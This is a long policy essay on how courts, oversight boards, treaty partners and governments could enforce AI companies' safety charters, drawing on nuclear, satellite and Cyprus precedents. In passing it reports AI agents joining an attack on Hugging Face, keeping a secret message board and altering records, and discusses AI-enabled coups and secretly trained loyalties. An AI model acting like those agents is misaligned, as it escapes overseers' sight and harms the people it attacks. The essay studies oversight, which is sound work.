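A court's ability to enforce its ruling depends heavily on who owns the project. If a private company owns it, the government can send police and regulators to enforce the ruling. If the government owns it, the court has to restrain the people who command the police. Nationalising an AGI project would therefore bring it under the constitution but take away the court's usual means of enforcement. The government might also fail to enforce a ruling against a private project if it badly wanted the project's technology.

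A statute would make it easier to enforce part of OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start assisting it. The legislature could define which rivals qualify, a regulator could refer the question to the court, and officials could then block OpenAI's releases. But assistance would require the company's active help. Like the Polish prime minister's office, the company could defeat the order mainly through inaction, for example by sending the rival its least useful researchers or taking months to hand over chips.

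### Meta's Oversight Board

A company can also set up a court for itself. Facebook, now called Meta, created the Oversight Board in 2020 to hear appeals of the company's decisions to remove content from its platforms or leave it up. The members are mostly lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians. People often call the board Facebook's supreme court, although its authority comes from documents that the company wrote.

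The board's binding power is narrow. It can overrule Meta on a particular post, and Meta then has seven days to comply unless that would break the law. It can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, which Meta must answer in public but may reject. In 2023 the board considered a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. It ordered Meta to take the video down and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but did not suspend the accounts.

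Meta's Oversight Board counts about three-quarters of the 300 or so recommendations from its first four years as ones Meta has carried out or reported progress on. That is a respectable record for advice, though the count gives a small change to a help page the same weight as a change of policy. Meta also decides which large questions the board considers. In 2022 it asked for guidance on posts about the war in Ukraine and then withdrew the request. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board criticised Meta that April for announcing the changes hastily.

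Meta funds its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust. It put in $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. The company can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling, which makes the board more secure than an ordinary safety team. But the money eventually runs out, so members who want the board to survive have an incentive to keep Meta willing to pay again. An AI company could weaken that incentive by putting in enough at the start to fund its board until the company expects to build AGI, and for several years after.

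The board's biggest weakness is its limited access to information. For decisions up to June 2021, it asked Facebook 156 questions, of which Facebook answered 130 in full, 12 in part and 14 not at all. Even a few refusals could matter. While deciding whether Facebook had been right to suspend Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, the board asked whether the platform's design had amplified his posts, and Facebook declined to answer.

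Facebook also did not mention cross-check when it referred the Trump case to the board. This programme gave millions of prominent users, including Trump, extra review before the company enforced its rules against them. After the board asked about it, the company said that it applied to only a small number of decisions. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the programme's true scale in September 2021, using documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. The board then reviewed cross-check at Meta's request but did not publish its advice until December 2022. Meta agreed to adopt 26 of the 32 recommendations at least in part.

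## States that are parties to a treaty

A government that owns an AGI project controls the police who would have to enforce a court order against it, but not other countries' police, armies or chip factories. If several governments founded a project by treaty, or agreed to supervise one another's projects, each could act as a guardian against the others, and none could cancel another's rights by passing a domestic law.

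No such treaty exists, but several groups have published designs for one. They disagree about whether member states should build AGI together or stop one another from building it.

### Designs for a treaty

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed giving one institution the sole right to develop advanced AI, while its members banned all other such work. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes a joint project in more detail and includes a draft treaty. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries that matter to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The founders would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI. Members would need the project's approval for any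 other training run above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations.

Countries would receive votes according to their investment, and the United States would hold 52%. Enforcing the treaty would take two-thirds of the votes. The other countries would together hold at most 48%, so they could not penalise the United States unless the treaty barred a member from voting on its own breach. The draft's main penalty, exclusion from AI-related trade, mainly threatens countries that stay outside the treaty and keep training large models.

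Forethought's proposal relies on hardware to restrain the United States. Half of the project's computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If engineers can make it work, each founder would also hold part of every encrypted model, and nobody could decrypt a model without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Any four of the nine founders could then keep a model locked. Using these powers would be much faster for the partners than holding a vote or going to court. But half of the data centres would be in the United States, where the government might disconnect the switches or copy a model while it was running.

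A joint project could also weaken outside restraints on its members. *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a forum essay, points out that other countries might restrain a single leading state by threatening war or withholding parts for chip-making. They would find it harder to restrain a consortium that contained the whole supply chain.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, wants states to stop one another from building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written for MIRI, that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Owners of chip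 clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (roughly $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to move them into monitored buildings. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve medium-sized training runs.

Under this draft, any member could complain about another. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The complaining state could then request a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to a suspected site. Penalties would range from extra monitoring and the loss of chips to sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or air strikes.

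An Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues try to compensate by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts and receive everything the treaty's technical staff learn. A smaller treaty member could complain about an American laboratory but could not force an inspection.

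Europeans have looked to CERN, the physics laboratory that governments founded in 1954, as a model. Chatham House says it has also been a model for research bodies in molecular biology and astronomy. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a laboratory that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. A board of national representatives would act as "guardian of the institution's mission", advised by two independent expert boards. Members that leaked technology or deliberately obstructed the mission could lose their votes, access or membership. Those penalties protect the laboratory from its members, but if its managers neglected the mission, governments would have to use their control over strategy and money.

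*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) also cites CERN, along with the aircraft maker Airbus, in proposing a partnership of "bridge powers" that do not want to depend on the United States or China. The partners could hold one another to a charter but would gain no rights over OpenAI or Anthropic.

| Design | Who may complain | Who inspects | Sanction | Who can block it |
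|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's joint project | No set procedure | The project, which oversees large training runs elsewhere | Exclusion from AI-related trade; founders can also shut down data centres or keep models locked | The United States can block a vote, but not a partner's use of the switches |
| Scher and colleagues' ban | Any member | The treaty's technical staff, plus American and Chinese intelligence | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, and force as a last resort | The United States or China, except that a state can use force before the council reviews it |
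| The Centre for Future Generations' laboratory | Member governments, through the board | Independent expert boards advise the members | Suspension of votes, restricted access, expulsion | Probably a large enough minority of members |

*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. It recommends a treaty with a few firm prohibitions, and then an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy. Scher and colleagues, who propose a treaty of their own, also admit that the political will for it does not exist yet.

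### A duty owed to every party

Treaty members may also be able to sue one another at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states. The ICJ once treated states much as American courts treat members of the public who want to sue a charity. In 1966 it rejected a case that Ethiopia and Liberia brought over apartheid in what is now Namibia, because neither country had a legal interest of its own.

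The court has since become more generous about which states may sue. Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad whom survivors accused of mass torture, had been living in Senegal since 1990. The Convention against Torture requires states to prosecute or extradite such suspects, and Belgium sued Senegal in 2009 for doing neither. Some of Habré's accusers had become Belgian citizens. The *Declaration of Judge Donoghue* (2012) explains that the court did not need to decide whether Belgium had a special connection to the case, because Senegal owed these duties to every party to the convention.

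Lawyers call such duties obligations *erga omnes partes*, Latin for "towards all parties". *On 'Obligations Erga Omnes Partes' in Public International Law* (Mejía-Lemos, 2014) summarises the judgment as holding that any party to a treaty can sue over a duty in which all the parties have a common interest. Senegal complied by setting up a special court with the African Union, and the court sentenced Habré to life in prison in 2016.

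In 2019, The Gambia sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention over its army's attacks on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The Gambia is more than 10,000 kilometres away and had suffered no injury. Bangladesh, where most of the refugees had fled, could not easily sue because it had not accepted the International Court of Justice's authority over such disputes. In July 2022, the court let The Gambia's case continue. Claus Kress, one of the judges, added in the *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Kress* (2022) that a state in this position need not show a separate interest of its own.

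On November 19, 2026, the court held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, according to Amos's *The Court Finally Said the Word* (2026). It ordered Myanmar to let refugees return safely, punish those responsible and pay compensation. Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment" (AFP, *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair*, 2026).

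A small country could sue a much larger one over an AI treaty, provided the treaty made safety a duty owed to all its members. The treaty would normally also need a clause accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction, because the court can hear a case only if both states have consented. The small country should also raise every complaint with the larger one before it sues. A commentary on *Belgium v. Senegal* notes that the court declined to hear Belgium's claims under customary international law. It declined because the two countries had no dispute about that law when Belgium filed. Scher and colleagues instead leave disputes to their Executive Council.

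Even when an uninjured state can sue, it may still be unclear what the state can do on its own. Kress noted that The Gambia's case against Myanmar did not raise the question of countermeasures, which are steps that would normally be unlawful but that a state takes in response to a breach, such as suspending its own obligations. An AI treaty should therefore list the penalties that members may impose. The Gambia waited seven years for its judgment, although within about ten weeks the court issued an interim order telling Myanmar to prevent genocide and preserve evidence.

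### Nicaragua's judgment against the United States

In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for laying mines in its harbours and arming the Contras, rebels fighting its left-wing government. The United States argued that the court had no authority over the dispute. After the court ruled that November that it did, the United States stopped taking part in the case, and the following year it withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. On June 27, 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law and owed Nicaragua compensation. Two days earlier, the House of Representatives had voted for $100 million in new aid to the Contras.

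A state that wins at the International Court of Justice can ask the UN Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua did so twice in 1986, after winning a case against the United States. Each time, eleven of the council's fifteen members voted for a resolution calling for compliance, three abstained and the United States vetoed it. The General Assembly then backed Nicaragua by 94 votes to 3, but it cannot compel a state to comply. Nicaragua gave up its claim for compensation in 1991, after voters had elected a government on better terms with the United States.

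Nicaragua had standing. Everyone could see that mines had damaged ships, so the chance of detection (*d* in the condition *d* × *e* × *L* > *G*) was close to one, but the chance of enforcement (*e*) was close to zero.

The same problem would affect any AI treaty whose members relied on the Security Council. The United States and China have most of the leading AI companies, and both have a veto. The council could act against a smaller member that trained a forbidden model, but not against either of them. The members would need penalties they could impose without the council's permission, such as refusing to sell chips.

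### North Korea and the inspectors

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids most of its members from making nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit these members' nuclear sites to check that no material is being diverted to bombs. Scher and colleagues borrow many of their inspection rules from this system.

North Korea admitted inspectors in 1992 and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs revealed two sites that looked like hidden stores for nuclear waste. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded to inspect both. North Korea refused and, in March, gave the three months' notice required to leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have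 taken effect.

The inspectors had done their job well, but the IAEA had nothing North Korea needed. The agency reported the breach to the Security Council, where North Korea's ally China opposed sanctions. In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about its earlier plutonium production.

The inspectors could not stop North Korea's plutonium programme, but that October the country agreed with the United States to freeze it in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors that would be harder to use for weapons. Inspectors watched the frozen sites for eight years. But they could not see what North Korea was doing elsewhere, and in October 2002 American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium.

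The United States and its partners imposed their main penalty, stopping the oil shipments, which left North Korea with little more to lose by restarting its reactor. In December it removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. On January 10, 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, counting the notice it had given ten years earlier towards the required period. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, and sanctions since then have not ended its programme.

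Scher and colleagues try to make their treaty harder to leave. A departing state would have to give a year's notice and use that year to hand over or disable its large clusters of chips. A state that wanted to build superintelligence might refuse, as North Korea would have, so they also mention stronger options, such as chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. A member could then penalise a departing state by not renewing the licences, whereas the IAEA had to persuade the Security Council to act.

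### Iran since June 2025

Iran has stayed in the NPT, but inspectors have learned little about the most sensitive parts of its nuclear programme since June 2025. It had already restricted them, for instance by removing some of their cameras in 2022. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board declared that Iran was breaking its inspection agreement. Israel, which has never joined the NPT, began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on June 22.

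Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites that the two countries bombed. It had 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium on June 13, 2025, but the IAEA can no longer establish the stock's size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). That amount would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency is also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared last year but has never let it inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

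At an IAEA meeting on November 19, 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that they were blaming the victim, according to the state broadcaster PressTV (2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*).

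Iran still has a legal duty to admit inspectors, but it is understandably reluctant, because if they reported which equipment had survived, the next raid could target it. That danger was real. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that a new war began on February 28, 2026 and nuclear sites were attacked again. EconoTimes reported in November that inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the last quarter. The IAEA's report that month asked Iran only for "incremental steps" towards letting them back, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

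The bombing destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's enrichment plants, so it probably delayed any Iranian bomb. It also left the other treaty members knowing much less about Iran's nuclear program. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes as a precedent for the use of force in their own draft, but they wrote only a few months later, when the gap in the inspectors' knowledge was much shorter. Using force could be worse with AI, because a state can copy a model to another site before an attack, which it cannot do with uranium. After the attack, it would have strong reason to hide the copy.

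### How Intelsat's smaller members gained power

The satellite organisation Intelsat is a more encouraging precedent, because its smaller members took power from a partner with a large technical lead. In the early 1960s the United States could have built a global satellite network by itself. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States preferred a joint network mainly to win developing countries' goodwill in the Cold War. The United States also needed other countries to agree on radio frequencies and allow ground stations on their land.

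The United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in 1964. It began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. COMSAT, a private company created by Congress, managed the system. The other members' main protection was that fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so Europe could not block these decisions indefinitely.

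By May 1971 the members had agreed on permanent terms that considerably reduced American power. The new agreements capped the American vote at 40%, no matter how much the country used the system. COMSAT would hand over management to Intelsat by 1979. Members could also set up separate regional networks, which the United States had opposed. The terms took effect in 1973.

The partners owed this success largely to a promise they had obtained in 1964. The interim agreements required the United States to convene talks on permanent terms and gave every member a say in those talks. The Europeans expected the American lead to shrink, so they wanted to bargain seriously later. The Americans accepted because they cared most about early decisions, especially the choice of satellites that could reach poor countries cheaply. By the time of the talks, refusing to share power would have damaged the goodwill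 that Intelsat was meant to create.

The United States had formally conceded the right to run regional satellite networks, but it could still block them in practice by refusing launches while Europe had no reliable rocket of its own. It launched the Franco-German satellite Symphonie in 1974 only after France and Germany had agreed not to use it commercially. That condition helped persuade European governments to pay for their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

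Forethought's draft AGI treaty follows Intelsat in postponing the permanent terms. Members would agree on them within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Postponement worked for Intelsat because the American lead was shrinking. If AGI helps its owner build better AI, the American lead may be growing when the talks begin, and Forethought accepts that the United States might then be less willing to give up influence. Forethought also leaves open whether members could enforce any commitment against a partner with a decisive strategic advantage. The partners would therefore do better to settle the permanent terms before AGI exists, while the United States still needs their help to build it.

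### The guarantee of Cyprus

Intelsat's members had votes and contracts, but Cyprus's guardians were allowed to act on their own. When the island became independent from Britain in 1960, most of its people were Greek Cypriots and nearly a fifth were Turkish Cypriots, and its constitution shared power between them. Greece, Turkey and Britain promised in the Treaty of Guarantee to protect the constitution and the island's independence. If one of them saw a breach, it had to consult the others. If they could not agree on joint action, each could act alone with "the sole aim" of restoring the arrangements of 1960.

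On July 15, 1974, Greek officers and their Cypriot allies overthrew the president of Cyprus with the support of the military government in Athens. They wanted to unite Cyprus with Greece, which the treaty forbade. Turkey asked Britain to join it in intervening. Britain declined, although it had two large military bases on the island. Turkish troops landed on July 20.

The new regime collapsed within three days, and so did the government in Athens. At that point Turkey could have claimed to have enforced the treaty. Its fear for Turkish Cypriots was reasonable, because they had suffered serious violence since 1963. But on August 14, while peace talks were failing, its army attacked again and occupied more than a third of the island. At least 160,000 Greek Cypriots lost their homes. Turkish troops are still there, in a breakaway state that only Turkey recognises.

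Each guarantor failed in a different way. Greece sponsored the breach, Britain stood aside, and Turkey used its right to act for ends the treaty did not allow. Lawyers still argue over whether "action" in the treaty ever included military force, since the UN Charter generally forbids it. The European Court of Human Rights ordered Turkey to pay €90 million for some of the consequences, but only in 2014, too late to deter what happened in 1974.

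Scher and colleagues put much tighter limits on the use of force in their treaty. A state that used force would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. It could not annex territory, and the Executive Council would review the attack. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block it from condemning an attack of their own. An AI laboratory would also tempt an unscrupulous guardian more than most targets. A state could send troops to shut one down and take its models, or use a supposed breach as an excuse to destroy a rival's chips.

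The danger is smaller if a guardian can withhold something without seizing anything. Founding members that refused to unlock a model would stop the project from using it without gaining a copy. If they were wrong that the project had breached its charter, they could unlock the model the next day.

### What inspectors could see

A nuclear inspector can swab a machine and find particles of enriched uranium from years before. Training a model leaves no such trace, and its records are computer files that people can delete and that AI agents can alter, as METR found after the Hugging Face attack.

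Chips are much easier to follow. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce them. Inspectors could count new chips as they left the factory, much as they now track uranium. The data centres that hold large numbers of chips are big buildings that use a lot of power. The IAEA already watches nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals, and similar equipment could show whether anyone had moved or rewired the chips.

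It is harder to see what the chips are doing. The same data centre can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon. With the methods of 2025, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so inspectors could have insisted on slow cables. But the Centre for Future Generations points out that progress now depends heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time producing answers. This looks more like ordinary use and may need less communication between chips.

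Better algorithms also let developers do more with fewer chips, so a limit that is safe this year may be too high the next. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the technical staff could lower the limits without an amendment, though the council could veto the change. But the staff would need to know that someone had found a better algorithm, and a small team could keep that secret. The draft therefore offers whistleblowers and their families asylum in other member countries.

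Members of a joint project would have an advantage over inspectors because their own scientists could work inside it every day. At OpenAI, such scientists might have noticed the agents' secret message board in May 2026, or at least heard colleagues talk about it. Rules about training would also cover models a company never releases. But the host government could still do its most sensitive work in a separate laboratory. Scher and colleagues expect armed forces and intelligence agencies to demand gentler inspections of their data centres, and a secret project would be easiest to hide there.

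Inspections would also have to be faster than they were in North Korea, which tested its first bomb more than thirteen years after the IAEA asked to see its hidden sites. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading American companies were only about six months ahead of their nearest Chinese competitor. A member that cheated for six months could therefore turn a tie into a substantial lead. The five-day deadline for answering a complaint would be fast enough, but the council could still spend months disagreeing about an inspection.

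### A treaty and the promise to stop and assist

A treaty could make OpenAI stop competing with a rival without anyone having to judge whether the rival was "value-aligned" or two years from success. In Forethought's design, member states would ban training runs above the limit unless the joint project ran or approved them. OpenAI, like every other developer, would have to stop its largest runs. It could then assist the project under contract, although the draft would not force it to lend researchers or chips.

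The treaty would bind governments, and each would have to make its own companies obey. If the United States let OpenAI continue, its partners could not outvote it, but they could shut down the joint project's data centres or stop selling chip-making machines to American companies. Either step would hurt the partners too, and shutting down the joint project would leave OpenAI with less competition.

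The members might also hire OpenAI to build AGI for them. Its rivals would then have to stop, and OpenAI would keep working with more money and computing power.

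## Which guardians keep leverage and information when the project pulls ahead

All the guardians described so far faced someone who still needed other people. OpenAI needed SoftBank's money in 2025, and Colombia's president would have needed thousands of officials to hold an illegal vote. As an AGI project pulls further ahead, it may need other people much less, and a guardian that can stop it today may have no leverage over it a few years later. We can divide this gradual change into three stages.

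In the early stage, the project leads its rivals by months. It buys chips from suppliers, raises money from investors and depends on staff who can leave. Outside experts can understand its models if they get to see them.

In the automated stage, AI systems do most of the project's research and engineering. They produce more code and experimental results than people can read, so outsiders cannot judge the work unaided. The project still needs chips and electricity, but it needs far fewer employees.

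In the decisive stage, the project has a decisive strategic advantage and could overcome anyone who tried to stop it, including a government.

The leading companies are probably still in the early stage, but they are moving towards the automated one. The best public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI. They would not have been surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or three times the old one. AI was still mainly helping people do research, though staff described early signs of it working more independently.

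Faster research also lets a project get further before its guardians act. California took four months to sue OpenAI after the July attack. In that time, a project working at twice its old pace would make as much progress as it used to make in eight months.

### What a project needs, and who can withhold it

A project in the early stage depends on many outsiders:

- Chips come mostly from Nvidia's designs and TSMC's factories, which use ASML's machines. These companies could refuse to sell, but they are unlikely to do so unless their governments make them.
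- Data centres need land and electricity. Cloud companies can end a contract, and local governments and utilities can refuse a permit or a grid connection.
- Money comes from investors, lenders and customers, any of whom can stop paying.
- Skilled staff can resign, and they have most influence when they threaten to do it together.
- Governments can bar a model from their markets.
- Governments also protect the project. Without police, courts and intelligence agencies, it would have more trouble keeping thieves and foreign spies away from its models.

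Almost none of these outsiders guard a charter. Anthropic's trustees supply nothing the company needs, and Nvidia has no right to enforce OpenAI's Charter. A contract could combine a supplier's leverage with a guardian's role. For example, a chip supplier could agree to suspend deliveries if a named assessor reported a serious breach of the charter, much as UCLA's donor could redirect its gift. The supplier would lose sales, so it would probably want its competitors to accept the same clause.

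Staff are likely to lose their influence first. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Coups* that anyone who seizes a country has always needed helpers, such as soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep the government running. A coup fails if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do the same work, the few people who controlled those systems would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

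They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly build AI systems that obey only them. Someone could secretly train a loyalty into a model, which would then carry it into the armed forces and agencies that adopted the model. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack.

The argument also applies to a company that wants to break its charter. An engineer whose manager wants to skip a safety test can object, resign or warn the attorney general. AI agents doing the same job will object only if their training leads them to. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but about 700 others took part.

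Automation could occasionally strengthen a guardian. OpenAI's directors failed to remove Altman in 2023 because nearly all the staff threatened to leave. If AI had been doing most of the work, that threat would have been weaker, and the directors might have carried on without them. But the board, not Altman, would have needed control of the AI systems, so a nonprofit board that expects to use its powers should find out now who controls the systems' accounts and passwords.

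Physical supplies should give outsiders leverage for longer, because even a very capable AI would need time to build a chip factory. But a project can stockpile chips, and once it has installed enough of them, its data centres will keep running even if its suppliers cut it off. To stop those data centres, a guardian would need control over their electricity or over chips that require regular permission to work.

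### The Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026

A government can already take an AI model off the market in a day. On June 12, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department relied on export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies foreigners may have. The ban covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including those who work at Anthropic, according to Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*.

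Americans could in theory have kept using the models. But Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* (Addington, 2026) reported that the public would get Fable 5 back on July 1.

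According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. The company was responding to pressure from the Trump administration rather than a formal order.

An executive order issued that month had called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to the top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had still not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

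This is the strongest evidence that a guardian could stop an AI company quickly in the early stage. The department did not have to persuade a judge first, and a company that deliberately breaks export controls risks criminal charges.

However, the power may be less secure than it looks. A Just Security essay published before the ban argued that the administration could not lawfully impose a licensing system without a basis in statute, and that courts would block an attempt. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Egan (2026), a former State Department legal adviser, called the controls "unprecedented". They were also hard to sustain while customers could get comparable models elsewhere. If a project were far ahead of its rivals, customers would have no good substitute and would press the government even harder to give the model back.

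The department restricted who could use two finished models. It was not enforcing Anthropic's charter, and Anthropic's American staff could keep developing the next model. To enforce a safety promise, a government would need authority over training and internal use, where an AGI project does its most important work.

### The guardians compared

The table compares the guardians as they are today. The Commerce Department has no right to enforce anyone's charter and is there for comparison.

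| Guardian | Standing | Information | Leverage | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Charity, corporate and consumer law | Regular meetings, subpoenas, whistleblowers | Court orders and penalties | 21 days' notice of some changes; four months from the July attack to California's suit |
| Donors | Only if their gifts had terms | Evidence from the lawsuit | Court orders | 21 months from Musk's filing to the verdict |
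| OpenAI's SSC | Can act without a court | Can ask for what it needs, but has no known staff | Can halt releases | Immediate in principle; no public record of action in the eight weeks between the agents' first internet access and OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's LTBT | Can act without a court | Can request information | Elects most directors | Immediate in principle; left a board seat empty for more than four months |
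| Shareholders of a PBC | $2 million of stock if the company is listed | Mostly board minutes | Court orders, if they get past the safe harbour | Almost a year from suit to ruling in the MPower case |
| Constitutional courts | Can rule when an authorised person asks | Evidence from the parties | Whatever officials will enforce | 111 days in South Korea |
| States that are parties to a treaty | Any party, if the treaty is drafted that way | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Chips, trade, keys to shared models | Five days for a state to answer a complaint in Scher and colleagues' draft; seven years for The Gambia's judgment |
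| US Commerce Department | Export-control law only | Voluntary early access to models | Can keep foreigners from using a model | One day |

Guardians who have to go to court would fall behind first. An attorney general, donor or shareholder has to notice a breach, understand it and then prove it. In the automated stage, a project might replace its models several times during one lawsuit, so the evidence might concern systems that no longer exist.

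Rules about public releases would also matter less in the automated stage, because the most important models may never be released. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers models the company uses internally. In May 2026, OpenAI published a narrower document to comply with SB 53. California can seek penalties if OpenAI breaks that document, but it largely covers models the company releases.

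The SSC and Anthropic's trustees are in a better position because they can act without a court and have a right to information. They could keep both advantages well into the automated stage if they had enough staff and the company's AI systems carried out their decisions.

States are likely to keep leverage longest. They can control electricity, chips and the use of force, and they can make penalties severe enough to matter to a company worth a trillion dollars. But they usually learn less about the laboratory than a trustee could learn by asking.

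### A worked example

The condition for deterrence, *d* × *e* × *L* > *G*, shows how an arrangement that works in the early stage can fail later. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a project can gain $5 billion by secretly skipping a safety test. Its guardian has a 50% chance of finding out in time and a 60% chance of then enforcing the charter, which would cost the project $30 billion. The expected loss is

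0.5 × 0.6 × $30 billion = $9 billion.

That is more than $5 billion, so the project does better by running the test.

In the automated stage, skipping the test might bring AGI several months closer and be worth $100 billion. *d* falls to 0.2 because the guardian understands less of what it sees, and *e* falls to 0.3 because the project's lawyers have excellent AI. If the penalty is still $30 billion, the expected loss is only $1.8 billion.

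If the guardian gets expert assessors inside the company and *d* rises to 0.8, the expected loss becomes $7.2 billion, which is still far too small. Even a guardian that caught and punished every breach could take only $30 billion from a project that stood to gain $100 billion.

A government might threaten a much larger loss, for example by keeping the project's models off the market and cutting off its chips until it gave up its gains. Say this raises *L* to $200 billion and *e* to 0.8. The expected loss is $32 billion without the assessors. With them it rises to $128 billion, and the project again does better by keeping to its charter. In this example, enforcing the charter takes both the assessors and the government.

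In the decisive stage, the guardian might still see everything, but the project can refuse to pay any penalty, so *L* is zero and the expected loss is too.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Guardians usually learn about a laboratory from its managers or from tests of finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

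Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. It announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive information.

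METR had already been studying Anthropic's internal data since August, and its November 5 reports suggest what such access can achieve. Anthropic's public risk report that August estimated that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, METR also saw a private version, in which Anthropic added that the pace might plausibly have doubled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low. But METR also thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a conclusion for which the public report alone would have given little basis.

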